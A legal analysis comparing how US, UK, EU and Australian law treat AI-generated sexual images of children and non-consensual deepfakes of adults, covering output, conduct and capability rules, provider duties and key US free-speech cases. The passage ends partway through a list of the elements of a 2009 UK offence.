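# Regulating what a model produces versus what a user does with it

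## Where the law can step in between a model and a harm

Some people have used AI image generators, which make pictures from written requests, other pictures, or both, to make sexual images of children and of adults who never agreed to appear in them. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the US reporting line for online child exploitation, linked roughly 4,700 of the reports it received in 2023 to generative AI. By 2025 the number had reached 400,000, according to an August 2026 overview by the National Association of Attorneys General. The 2025 figure counts reports rather than images, and it includes reports of uploaded older material and written requests as well as finished pictures.

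Legislators have responded with laws that apply at different points between the building of a model and an injury to a person. Four terms help distinguish these laws.

An *output rule* forbids a kind of content regardless of how it is used. The clearest example is a ban on possession, which a person breaks by keeping the file even if they never show it to anyone. A *conduct rule* punishes an act, such as making, requesting or sharing an image of someone without their consent. A *capability rule* forbids making, supplying or possessing a tool because of what it can produce or what its maker intends it to produce, even if nobody has produced anything with it. A *provider duty* requires a company to take steps to stop its system or service from producing or spreading forbidden content.

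Few statutes fit exactly into one category. English law forbids making, possessing and sharing child sexual abuse material (CSAM, which older statutes and judgments call "child pornography"), and making and sharing are acts. But the offences depend on the content of the image, regardless of anyone's consent or what the offender meant to do with it, so the law works as an output rule.

### Who controls the model, and what it is for

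A hosted service runs a model on the company's own computers, so the company can refuse a user's request, check the result before delivering it and report what it finds. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini work this way. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download them and run the model at home. The developer then cannot see the requests or results, and cannot recall the copies. The National Association of Attorneys General points out that US reporting law relies on platforms to detect material on their own servers. Generation on a private machine therefore goes largely undetected. If a firm offers an open-weight model through a website, that firm can refuse requests.

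Tools also differ in purpose. A nudification tool, which turns ordinary pictures of a person into fake nude or sexual ones, is purpose-built and has little other use. A general-purpose model has many uses, most of them lawful, but it may also produce an unlawful image if its safeguards are weak or missing. Further training can turn a general-purpose model into something close to a purpose-built one. Offenders do this with off-the-shelf models and sell the results to one another, according to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

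### Three kinds of depiction

A *wholly virtual image* depicts no real, identifiable person. A *morphed image* is one that someone has altered to show a real, identifiable child in a sexual scene. UK statutes use the term *purported intimate image* for an image made or altered with technology so that it appears to show a real adult in an intimate state. All three can look like photographs. They differ legally in whether they depict a real person who can complain of the image, and whether that person is a child.

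In the US, prosecutors can use the federal child pornography statutes if a real child is identifiable. If no such child exists, they generally have to use an obscenity statute, which does not require that the minor be real. Obscenity is a narrow category of sexual material, defined by a three-part test from the Supreme Court's decision in *Miller v. California* (1973). The First Amendment does not protect it outside the home.

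The distinction matters less in English law. The main statute covers any indecent "pseudo-photograph" of a child, meaning an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. A realistic virtual image and a morphed one therefore fall under the same offence. In *R v Jaycock* (2024), which involved morphed images of real children, the dispute before the Court of Appeal was over the sentence. The Public Defender Service's *Sentencing* note explains that the judges had to decide whether to treat the case as production or possession.

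In many countries, a sexual image of an adult is lawful if that person consented to it. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compared laws on sexual deepfakes of adults across several continents. Many jurisdictions punish distributing these images, and a smaller but growing number also punish making one or asking someone else to make it.

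### What a court needs for a conviction

A criminal offence usually has a *mental element*, which is what the accused must have known or intended. Under English law, even downloading a copy of an indecent image of a child counts as "making" one. But according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the police chiefs, the act must be deliberate, and the person must know that the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent image of a child, so coming across one by accident is not an offence. Australian federal law requires somewhat less, because the accused must intend to access or send the material but need only be reckless about whether it is child abuse material.

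A *possession offence* punishes having a thing. In *Okoro* (2018), summarised in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Extreme Pornography* guidance, the Court of Appeal set out what possession means for digital files. The images must be in the suspect's custody or control, so that the suspect could access them, and the suspect must know that he or she has images. The prosecution does not have to show that the suspect knew what was in them, but not knowing can be a defence.

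The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is unclear. Normally the prosecution must prove every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. A *statutory defence* is an exception that the legislature writes into the offence. Some of these defences carry a *reverse burden*, which means the accused must prove that the exception applies. For example, a moderator in England who copies an illegal image to report it has such a defence, but must prove that the copy was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The Crown Prosecution Service argues that this arrangement protects people who have to handle these images while obstructing abusers who would use the same excuse. Under many Australian defences, the accused only has to point to some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence.

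The obvious way for AI developers to find out whether a model will produce CSAM is to try to make it do so. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, US federal law has no exception for that kind of testing, so a safety researcher risks prosecution. The UK's 2026 Act lets a minister authorise organisations to carry it out.

### One case from end to end

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose image model and publishes its weights. A stranger adapts the model to produce sexual images, and a small firm offers the adapted version through a website. A customer requests a picture, the site generates it, and the customer keeps it and later sends it to other people. This hypothetical case is set in England, with notes on other countries where their law differs.

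| Link in the chain | Who may be liable | Rules that can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Developer | Capability rule, provider duty |
| Adapting it | Adapter | Capability rule |
| Hosting it | Operator and its directors | Capability rule, provider duty |
| Requesting an image | User | Conduct rule |
| The image comes into existence | User, less often the operator | Output rule (children), conduct rule (adults) |
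| Keeping it | User | Output rule |
| Sharing it | User, and the platform that carries it | Output rule, conduct rule, provider duty |

Unless the training data contain CSAM, only capability rules can apply during training, because there is not yet a generated image, or a person depicted in one, for output and conduct rules to cover. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing", including a program or a service, for use in creating CSAM. The government says in its factsheet that this "will not criminalise AI developers". The factsheet does not bind courts, but the wording of the offence also suggests that general-purpose models fall outside it, since they are not made for that use.

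A developer faces more legal risk in the European Union, where the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act. The amendment bans putting an AI system on the market if its intended purpose is to generate CSAM, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans putting a system on the market without reasonable safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. This second ban combines a capability rule with a provider duty, and it can apply to a general-purpose product. The developer in the invented case could reply that bare weights are not yet a "system", and that the adapter had to do substantial technical work first. These replies are untested, because both bans apply only from 2 December 2026, according to the online guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.

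The English capability rules are aimed most clearly at people who adapt models. According to the factsheet, until 2026 AI-generated CSAM was illegal in the UK, but a model optimised to produce it was not. The new CSAM offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering such a generator and carries up to five years in prison. The official text of the Act's Part 5, *Sexual offences and offenders*, still marked the offence as not in force on 25 August 2026. A parallel offence for generators of purported intimate images took effect on 29 June 2026. It carries up to three years in prison and does not cover merely possessing the tool.

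The firm that runs the website supplies a service, so both offences can apply to it as well as to the adapter. For purported intimate images, the test is what a reasonable person would think the service is for, and the firm has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. A director who consented to or connived in the offence is personally guilty. A company that only stores the adapted model for a customer commits no offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out.

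The customer's request is the first point at which the law can act on a person's choice about a particular picture. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to request an intimate image of a real adult without consent or a reasonable belief in consent, and a separate offence to create one. Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act* dates the start of these offences to 6 February 2026. Australian federal law also punishes anyone who solicits child abuse material online.

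Once the site has generated the picture, it is harder to say who made it. The customer acted deliberately and knew what the request was for. The company's computers did the work, possibly without any employee seeing the result, so an offence that requires knowledge is hard to apply to the company. This is a practical argument for provider duties, which depend on whether the company took the required precautions and do not require a guilty mind about the individual image.

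If the customer only keeps the file, whether that is a crime depends on the kind of depiction. Crown Prosecution Service guidance describes two English possession offences for images of children. One covers indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs, and the other covers non-photographic images, including cartoons and drawings, that meet a stricter test. In the US, possessing a morphed image of a real child is a federal crime, but the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) that prosecutors could not charge a man for keeping obscene, wholly virtual images at home. Possession offences are less common for fake images of adults. Bailie lists South Korea, with a maximum sentence of three years, and the Netherlands, with a maximum of one.

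The legal systems agree most about sharing. Australia punishes transmitting a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent with up to six years in prison, or seven if the sender also made it. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to publish such an image of an identifiable person and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The UK's 2026 Act adds its own 48-hour duty, with personal criminal liability for failures to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). Certain UK platforms must also report the child abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's summary, *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports under UK Online Safety Act*. A platform can owe these duties even if it had no part in generating the image.

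### Three answers older than generative AI

Legislatures and courts addressed virtual child pornography long before a text prompt could produce it. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that merely appeared to show minors. It had earlier allowed bans on child pornography because making it harmed real children, and that reason did not apply to images made without a child. The UK Parliament, by contrast, had extended its child protection statute to pseudo-photographs in 1994, and in 2009 it added a possession offence for cartoons and other non-photographic images. Australian laws are broader still. New South Wales' *Crimes Act 1900* covers material that depicts or describes a person who "is, appears to be or is implied to be, a child", if reasonable persons would find it offensive in all the circumstances.

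This history makes the subject a good test of the choice between regulating what a model produces and what a user does. Almost nobody in the debate defends the images, so the disagreement is mostly about legal method. Wholly virtual images also isolate the central issue, because no child is involved in making them and they show no identifiable person. A ban on them therefore has to rest on the content itself or on what it may lead people to do.

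The evidence is uneven, though, because output rules have been tested in decades of prosecutions and appeals, while the bans on generators in the invented case are months old or not yet in force. Revulsion at the material may also have led legislators to accept broader prohibitions than they would for other kinds of speech or software.

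## The case for punishing harm to real people: US free speech law

US law protects virtual sexual images more than English or Australian law does, largely because US courts ask whether making or sharing an image harmed a real person. The rules come from Supreme Court decisions on the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Films, photographs and drawings count as speech. A law that bans some of them for their content usually has to satisfy *strict scrutiny*, unless they belong to one of a few unprotected categories. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that, under this test, the government must prove that its law is the least speech-restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. The two unprotected categories that matter for virtual images are obscenity and child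 pornography, and the Court gave different reasons for leaving each unprotected.

### Obscenity and the privacy of the home

Georgia convicted a man of knowingly possessing obscene matter after police found three reels of film in his home. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), holding that states' broad power over obscenity does not extend to mere possession in the home. Georgia had argued that it was protecting the individual's mind from the effects of the films. The Court answered that a state "has no business telling a man" what to read or watch in his own house. It conceded in a footnote that compelling reasons might justify a ban on possessing some other materials.

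The right is narrow. In the early 1970s the Court held that it did not include a right to sell obscene material, import it for private use or carry it across state lines. A person may therefore keep at home something that nobody may lawfully sell to him. According to a 1971 ruling quoted in the full opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), this is possible because the right rests on privacy and freedom of thought, so it does not depend on whether the First Amendment protects obscenity.

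Under the three-part test in *Miller v. California* (1973), which courts still use, material is obscene only if all of the following are true:

1. An average person, using the community's current standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex.
2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct that the law specifically defines, and does so in a patently offensive way.
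3. The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Jurors apply community standards to the first two parts of the test but not to the third. Judges can also overrule a jury's finding of obscenity, because some material is not obscene as a matter of law. Courts have still struggled to apply the test from case to case, according to *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026), a request for Supreme Court review on behalf of an Arkansas man convicted over cartoons.

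### Why images of real children form a separate category

*New York v. Ferber* (1982) began when a man sold two films of boys to an undercover police officer. New York's highest court struck down the state law he had broken, partly because it also covered material that was not obscene, such as medical books. The Supreme Court reinstated the law and held that child pornography is unprotected whether or not it is obscene.

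The Court's main reason was the state's interest in preventing the sexual abuse of children. The films were a permanent record of that abuse, so circulating them added to the children's injury, and the prospect of selling them gave people a motive to commit more abuse. The Court also thought the value of such material "exceedingly modest". Under *Ferber*, a prosecutor does not have to prove the first two parts of the *Miller* test. According to the UNC School of Government, it is enough to prove that the children in the material are real and that the activity shown is sexual.

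Eight years later, an Ohio man convicted of keeping photographs of adolescents at home relied on *Stanley*, and in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court rejected his argument. It said that Georgia had tried to regulate a man's mind, whereas Ohio was trying to protect victims by destroying the market for the pictures. It added that the images prolonged the injury to the children in them, and that evidence suggested offenders used such pictures to seduce other children. *Osborne* therefore permits a pure output rule, a ban on keeping a file, but the justification still lies in conduct, because somebody had to abuse a child to make the picture.

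### The 2002 ruling on virtual images

Congress tested the limits of that justification with the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996. The Act extended the federal ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and to material promoted in a way that conveyed that impression. The ban could therefore cover a computer-generated picture or a film with a young-looking adult actor. The challengers in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) were a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer, according to the O'Connor Institute's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*.

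They brought a *facial* challenge, which attacks a statute as written. An *as-applied* challenge attacks only its use against a particular person on particular facts. Free speech law makes facial challenges easier through the doctrine of overbreadth, under which a court strikes down a law that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its lawful applications. The doctrine can help even a challenger whose own speech the state could lawfully punish, because other people would otherwise censor themselves to avoid prosecution. Corn-Revere's *Cyberspace Cases Force Court to Reexamine Basic Assumptions of Obscenity* quotes the Court's remark that the 1996 Act was a "textbook example" of why such challenges exist.

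The Court struck down both provisions by six votes to three. The Act did not follow the *Miller* test, so it covered works with serious value, and the justices thought it could reach scenes in the films *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. *Ferber* could not support the Act either, because virtual images record no crime and making them creates no victim. The government's four remaining arguments concerned the indirect effects of the images.

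The government argued that adults could use virtual images to groom children. The Court replied that the state may punish adults who give unsuitable material to children, but may not ban "speech fit for adults" because a child might see it.

The government also claimed that the images whet the appetites of paedophiles and encourage them to commit abuse. The Court said that a mere tendency to encourage crime was not enough, and that the government had shown only a "remote connection" between the images and any resulting abuse. Because this answer rested partly on evidence, a future government could still try to show the "significantly stronger, more direct connection" that the Court required.

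The government argued that it could not eliminate the market for real abuse images while virtual images circulated as part of it. The Court found this implausible. It reasoned that if buyers could not tell the two apart, virtual images would drive out real ones, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer could supply the same product. The Court assumed that buyers would accept the substitute, which nobody could check in 2002. In a report quoted by Hall and Carpenter, a Senate committee concluded the next year that realistic virtual images were still "prohibitively expensive" to make.

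The remaining argument was that if virtual images looked real, defendants could claim that their real images were virtual, and prosecutors would struggle to prove otherwise. The Court answered, in a passage collected in the University of Virginia's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, that the government "may not suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech".

The 1996 Act let some defendants escape conviction by proving that they had used only adults. The Court doubted that the government could make a speaker prove his speech lawful. It found the defence too narrow in any case, because it did not cover people who merely possessed an image or had made one entirely by computer.

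Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but warned that proof might become harder. He noted that the government could not name a defendant who had won an acquittal by claiming that his images were computer-generated. But if technology advanced until prosecutors could no longer prove that any image showed a real child, he wrote, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating "some narrow category of 'lawful speech'" to enforce the laws against real abuse images. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought this danger was already close enough to justify regulation. She would have struck down the ban on films with young-looking adults and upheld the ban on virtual images that people could not tell from real ones.

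### What Congress rebuilt

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003. The Senate committee wrote that it had drafted its bill to work within the 2002 decision rather than challenge it. One part of the Act narrowed the definition of child pornography from computer images that appear to show a minor to those "indistinguishable" from a picture of a real one. The Act also broadened the defence for people who can prove that no actual minor took part, so that it covers possession and wholly virtual images. This addresses the proof problem by shifting the burden to the accused. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution allows that shift.

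The other part returned to obscenity law. Section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers obscene visual depictions "of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and computer-generated pictures, that show a real or fictional minor in sexually explicit conduct. Subsection (a) punishes producing, distributing or receiving such a depiction, or possessing it with intent to distribute. Subsection (b) punishes simple possession. The penalties match those for images of real children, which Hall and Carpenter criticise because prosecutors need not show harm to any actual minor.

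Each subsection also has an alternative version that applies to certain sexual acts and requires only the third part of the *Miller* test, a lack of serious value. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial judge in Iowa held that version overbroad because it could cover images that were not obscene. Since then, prosecutors have mostly relied on the version that requires obscenity.

The PROTECT Act also made it a crime to offer or request child pornography. The defendant in *United States v. Williams* (2008) had offered such pictures to an undercover agent in an internet chat room. He argued that the provision was overbroad because it could punish someone who had no illegal pictures at all. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment does not protect offers to provide, or requests to obtain, something illegal. This holds even if the material turns out not to exist,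 much as a person can commit a crime by trying to buy drugs from a police officer who has none.

*Williams* therefore supports a conduct rule that depends on what the speaker believes or wants others to believe. Someone who advertises a virtual image as a picture of a real child breaks the law, and so does someone who asks for an obscene virtual image. The Court added that people could still offer and seek virtual images that are not obscene, as long as they made clear that the images were virtual. Under that reasoning, a written request to another person for illegal material can be a crime, but the case did not raise the question of a request typed into a program.

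### Morphed images: a real child without recorded abuse

The 1996 Act had a separate provision on morphed images, which the Free Speech Coalition did not challenge. The Court left it standing without deciding whether the First Amendment protects such images, but said that they "implicate the interests of real children" and so come closer to *Ferber*. A morphed image may record no sexual abuse, so *Ferber*'s reasoning about circulation fits it better than the reasoning about production, because the child can suffer when other people see the picture.

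Federal appeals courts have upheld punishment for morphed sexual images of identifiable children, though for different reasons. In *United States v. Hotaling* (2011), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment does not protect such images because they injure the child's reputation and emotional well-being. The Fifth Circuit agreed in *United States v. Mecham* (2020), a possession case. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where the bodies in the picture belonged to adults, the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny rather than treating the image as automatically unprotected. It upheld the conviction because the government had a compelling interest in protecting the child and no less restrictive way to do so.

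*Doe v. Boland* (2012) took the principle furthest, applying it to images made as court exhibits. A lawyer had altered ordinary pictures of two real children to help the defence in criminal cases show how hard it was to tell real abuse images from fakes. The children sued him, and the Sixth Circuit upheld an award of $150,000 to each. The judges reasoned that he could have made his point without using identifiable children.

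The New Hampshire Supreme Court reached the opposite result on private possession in *State v. Zidel* (2008). It held that the state could not punish a man for keeping morphed images to himself, because the children suffered no harm from pictures that nobody had circulated. The courts disagree about when the injury happens. If it happens when other people see the image, only sharing should be a crime. But the law can punish possession too if the injury happens when someone makes the image, or if the image's existence creates a constant risk of exposure. Most appeals courts have accepted some form of this broader view.

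### *United States v. Anderegg*

None of these precedents directly settled whether the government could punish someone for having in their home an obscene image of a child who did not exist. *Stanley* concerned obscenity in general, *Osborne* concerned real children, and *Free Speech Coalition* concerned images that need not be obscene. The question reached the Seventh Circuit in the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin.

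According to the government, Anderegg ran the image model Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to produce hundreds of realistic images. In October 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported that an account had sent such images to a minor in a direct message, and investigators traced the account to him. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing and distributing obscene depictions of minors and possessing at least one. They also charged him with transferring obscene material to a child under sixteen. They conceded that the images depicted no actual child. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and left the other three in place, and the government appealed.

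Prosecutors first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the case involved interstate commerce. Section 1466A applies only if the image, or the materials used to make it, crossed state or national borders. The government planned to prove that Anderegg's computer had crossed such a border and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Prosecutors argued that the charge therefore punished him for using interstate commerce to obtain obscene images, which *Stanley* does not give anyone a right to do.

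The court rejected the argument on 25 August 2026. Congress includes a commerce requirement like this one because it has no general power to punish crime and must tie most offences to a power the Constitution gives it. The requirement usually has nothing to do with why the conduct is wrong. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too, and the later cases that narrowed *Stanley* all involved importing, transporting or distributing. At oral argument, the government admitted that its possession charge rested solely on what Anderegg kept at home. If the court had accepted the argument, little would have remained of *Stanley*, because almost every computer contains parts from another state or country.

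The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material about adults, citing a sentence in *Williams* that used those words. The judges read the sentence as a loose summary of the difference between obscenity and real child pornography. The decision in *Stanley* had depended on where the films were rather than on their subject.

The government might still override the right if it had a compelling reason, a possibility that the footnote in *Stanley* had left open. It made the same four arguments as in 2002, on grooming, encouragement, the market and proof. The court compared the old and new briefs, found them largely the same, and held that *Free Speech Coalition* had already rejected every argument. The court also looked briefly at research on whether viewing such images leads to abuse, but reached no firm conclusion.

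This is the most contestable step in the opinion. In 2002 the Supreme Court weighed those arguments against a law that banned speech the First Amendment protects. Section 1466A covers only obscenity, which has no such protection outside the home, so an argument that failed then might still justify the narrower law. The Seventh Circuit answered that *Stanley* separately protects possession at home, and that the government needs a compelling reason to override that protection, whatever the material's legal status elsewhere. A lower court could hardly find a compelling reason in arguments the Supreme Court had called remote and implausible.

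Judge John Lee, who wrote the opinion, also wrote a concurrence, which one of the two other judges joined. He agreed that precedent decided the case but asked for further guidance from the Supreme Court "if an appropriate case should arise". He quoted Thomas's 2002 warning and suggested that, according to some experts, what Thomas foresaw may already have happened. He also raised the possibility, which the government had not argued, that demand for AI-generated images increases demand for the real abuse images on which models can train. The court could not assess these questions on the record it had. *Anderegg* was also a poor test of the problem of proof, since prosecutors had already conceded that no real child appeared in the images.

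Others want the Supreme Court to intervene. Lyons (2026) argues in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* that the 2002 Court could not have imagined AI-generated material on this scale and that its reasoning at least needs reconsidering. In *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, Calvert (2026) also calls on the justices to clarify the law. Both wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The government's usual 90 days for petitioning the Court ran out on 23 November 2026, though a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. By early December there was no public sign of a petition, or of a rehearing in the Seventh Circuit.

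### How much the home exception protects

The Eighth Circuit has upheld section 1466A twice, in cases that differ from Anderegg's. In *United States v. Buie* (2019) it rejected a facial challenge to the possession offence because the statute covers only obscene images. That ruling is compatible with *Anderegg*, which struck down the offence only as applied to one man's possession of images at home.

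In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit heard an appeal from a man whom a jury had convicted of receiving three anime images. Seaton argued that the statute was unconstitutional as applied to drawings of children who did not exist. The court replied that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images "regardless of whether the images depict real or fictional children". It distinguished the 2002 decision because the law at issue there had no obscenity requirement. Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, then asked the Supreme Court to hold that a rough cartoon cannot be obscene when no child was involved. In the Solicitor General's *Waiver* (2026), dated 27 March, the government declined to respond unless the Court asked it to. Five months later, the concurring judges in *Anderegg* were still waiting for an appropriate case.

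| Depiction | Making or sharing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Real child | Punishable (*Ferber*) | Punishable (*Osborne*) |
| Morphed image of a real child | Punishable, according to federal appeals courts | Usually punishable (*Mecham*; contrast *Zidel*) |
| Wholly virtual and obscene | Punishable under section 1466A | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (*Anderegg*) |
| Wholly virtual, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

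Courts and prosecutors must follow these categories, but online platforms have less reason to. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn expects platforms to report both computer-generated and real images, because the law requires them to report real ones.

The home exception gives limited protection to people who possess obscene virtual images, because prosecutors can instead charge them for how they got the images. They can charge receipt if the owner downloaded an image, as they did with Seaton, or production if he generated it, a charge still pending against Anderegg. Both offences carry a minimum sentence of five years, while simple possession by a first offender carries no minimum.

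Generative AI makes this gap important because a person who generates an image at home produces it and begins to possess it at the same moment. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether *Stanley* protects private production. If *Stanley* does not, a user who may lawfully keep the image can still go to prison for creating it. If it does, the exception covers anyone who runs a model at home and shows no one the results.

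### What the 2025 age-verification ruling may change

The Supreme Court's most recent decision in this area, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc., et al. v. Paxton* (2025), concerned age verification rather than virtual images. It upheld a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see much of that material, and the Court had applied strict scrutiny to a similar federal law in 2004. This time it applied *intermediate scrutiny*, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that minors have no right to the material, so the law regulated unprotected activity and burdened adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues dissented. They called the law a direct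 regulation of speech based on its content, and objected that having to hand over personal information would deter adults from lawful viewing.

The Congressional Research Service sees the decision as a possible shift that could matter for AI services. Read broadly, it suggests that when a law targets unprotected speech, courts may apply the easier test to any incidental burden on protected speech. A state could then defend a law requiring image generators to block obscene output, even if the filters sometimes blocked lawful pictures. The majority also relied on obscenity statutes and rulings from the 1800s. *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age* (Candeub, 2026), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, treats the case as a possible sign that judges have become more open to controlling pornography.

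Civil libertarians regard that shift as a mistake. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), says the ruling "overturns a generation of precedent". The libertarian Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* criticises the Court for testing burdens on speech differently from bans. Yet that distinction limits how far *Paxton* can support a possession offence, because Texas left adults free to see the material once they had proved their age, whereas a possession offence leaves them no lawful way to keep it. The Seventh Circuit also found that *Paxton* did not help the government, and quoted it for the proposition that precedents keep their force even when technology has changed dramatically.

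### The position in its defenders' terms

FindLaw's *The Supreme Court Gets It Right in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* defends the 2002 ruling while accepting that depicting children having sex offends a shared sense of what is right. It argues that suppressing every virtual depiction would not end child abuse and would make it harder for artists to help the public confront abuse, such as that committed by clergy. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* makes a broader argument about thought, describing the 1996 Act as a ban on "the visual depiction of an idea" and welcoming the Court's rebuke to a government acting as the "thought police".

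The same principle has limited later bills that apply only to obscene images. When California considered a possession ban in 2024, Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* pointed out that the bill's obscenity requirement satisfied *Free Speech Coalition* but not *Stanley*.

On this view, the state can still imprison people who abuse children, record the abuse or keep the recordings. It can also punish anyone who sends obscene material to a child, distributes it to adults, or asks for pictures of real abuse. But it may not punish a person for a private fiction on the theory that the fiction might lead to a crime. In 2002 the Court, quoting an older decision, said that the ordinary deterrents to crime in a free society are "education and punishment for violations of the law".

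## The case for banning the image itself: UK and Australian law

Legislatures in the UK and Australia have mostly banned sexual images of children based on what the image looks like, whereas US courts start by asking whether it harmed a real child. In the UK and Australia, a person can go to prison for keeping such an image even if the child never existed and nobody else sees it. These output rules are older than generative AI, and they apply to AI-generated images even though they don't mention AI.

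### The first UK layer: anything that looks like a photograph

As first enacted, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* made it an offence to take an indecent photograph of a child, to distribute or show one, to possess one with a view to distributing or showing it, or to advertise such photographs. In 1994 Parliament extended each of these offences to pseudo-photographs. It also added the words "or to make" after "to take", which cover images made without a camera. The changes took effect in February 1995.

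The Act also sets a test for whether an invented person is a child. The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives the impression that the person shown is under 18, or if that is the predominant impression despite some adult physical characteristics. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, the jury decides the person's age itself, without expert evidence. The jury also decides whether the picture is indecent, using an objective standard. The motive of whoever took the picture is irrelevant.

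English courts have interpreted "making" broadly. Besides downloading, it can include opening an email attachment or displaying a live stream, if the person has the necessary knowledge. Deliberately generating an image with AI fits the word more naturally than any of these acts. Prosecutors now prefer this charge to simple possession, a separate offence under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, because possession requires that the suspect could still access the file. Making also carries a higher maximum sentence than the five years for simple possession. *What are Pseudo Photographs & Images Charges?*, by the law firm Lawtons, gives it as ten years. Because English law criminalises both making and possession, it avoids the result that *Anderegg* left possible in the US, where a user might lawfully keep an image and still go to prison for generating it.

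The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to identify a pseudo-photograph by asking whether the image would look like a photograph if printed. High-quality AI images can pass that test. A cruder object failed it in *Goodland v DPP* (2000), where the defendant had taped a piece of one photograph onto another. The High Court held that the result did not appear to be a photograph, as the law firm Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo photograph* explains.

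A person accused of distributing these images, or of possessing them in order to distribute them, has a defence if he proves that he had a legitimate reason, or that he had not seen the images and had no cause to suspect they were indecent. The same two defences apply to simple possession, along with a third for people who were sent an image they had not asked for and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person accused of making an image has no general defence of legitimate reason, only narrow exceptions, mainly for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator.

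### The second UK layer: drawings, cartoons and other images

The 1994 amendment did not cover images that did not look like photographs. In April 2007 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, opened a consultation on banning possession of these images too. According to Pinsent Masons' *Government proposes expanded child porn definitions*, the ministry argued that people could alter images until they no longer looked enough like photographs for the existing law to apply. Police and children's organisations had told the ministry that such images were increasingly common and that officers often found them alongside photographs. Officers could not prosecute the owner or confiscate the images, although selling or distributing them was already illegal under the Obscene Publications Act.

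The Home Office was also concerned that the images would encourage paedophiles to abuse children and that adults might use them for grooming, according to CYP Now's *Consultation of the week*. The government admitted in its consultation paper that it was "unaware of any specific research" into whether viewing such images was linked to offences against children, and it relied on what police and child welfare organisations believed.

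Parliament closed part of the gap in 2008 by extending the 1978 Act to images derived from photographs. Index on Censorship's *Free Speech & The Law* (2020), a guide from an organisation that campaigns for free expression, notes that the definition of a photograph now includes tracings. The rest of the gap required a new offence. Section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* bans possession of a "prohibited image of a child" in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and has been in force since April 2010. The prosecution must prove all of the following:

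1. The defendant possessed the image. It can be still or moving, or data that a computer can convert into an image. Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs do not count, because the older law covers them.
2. The image shows a child, meaning someone under 18. The impression it gives is again decisive, and the child can be imaginary.
3. The image is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume that its maker produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal.
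4. The image either portrays one of the sexual acts listed in the statute or focuses solely or principally on specified intimate parts of a child's body.
5. The image is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

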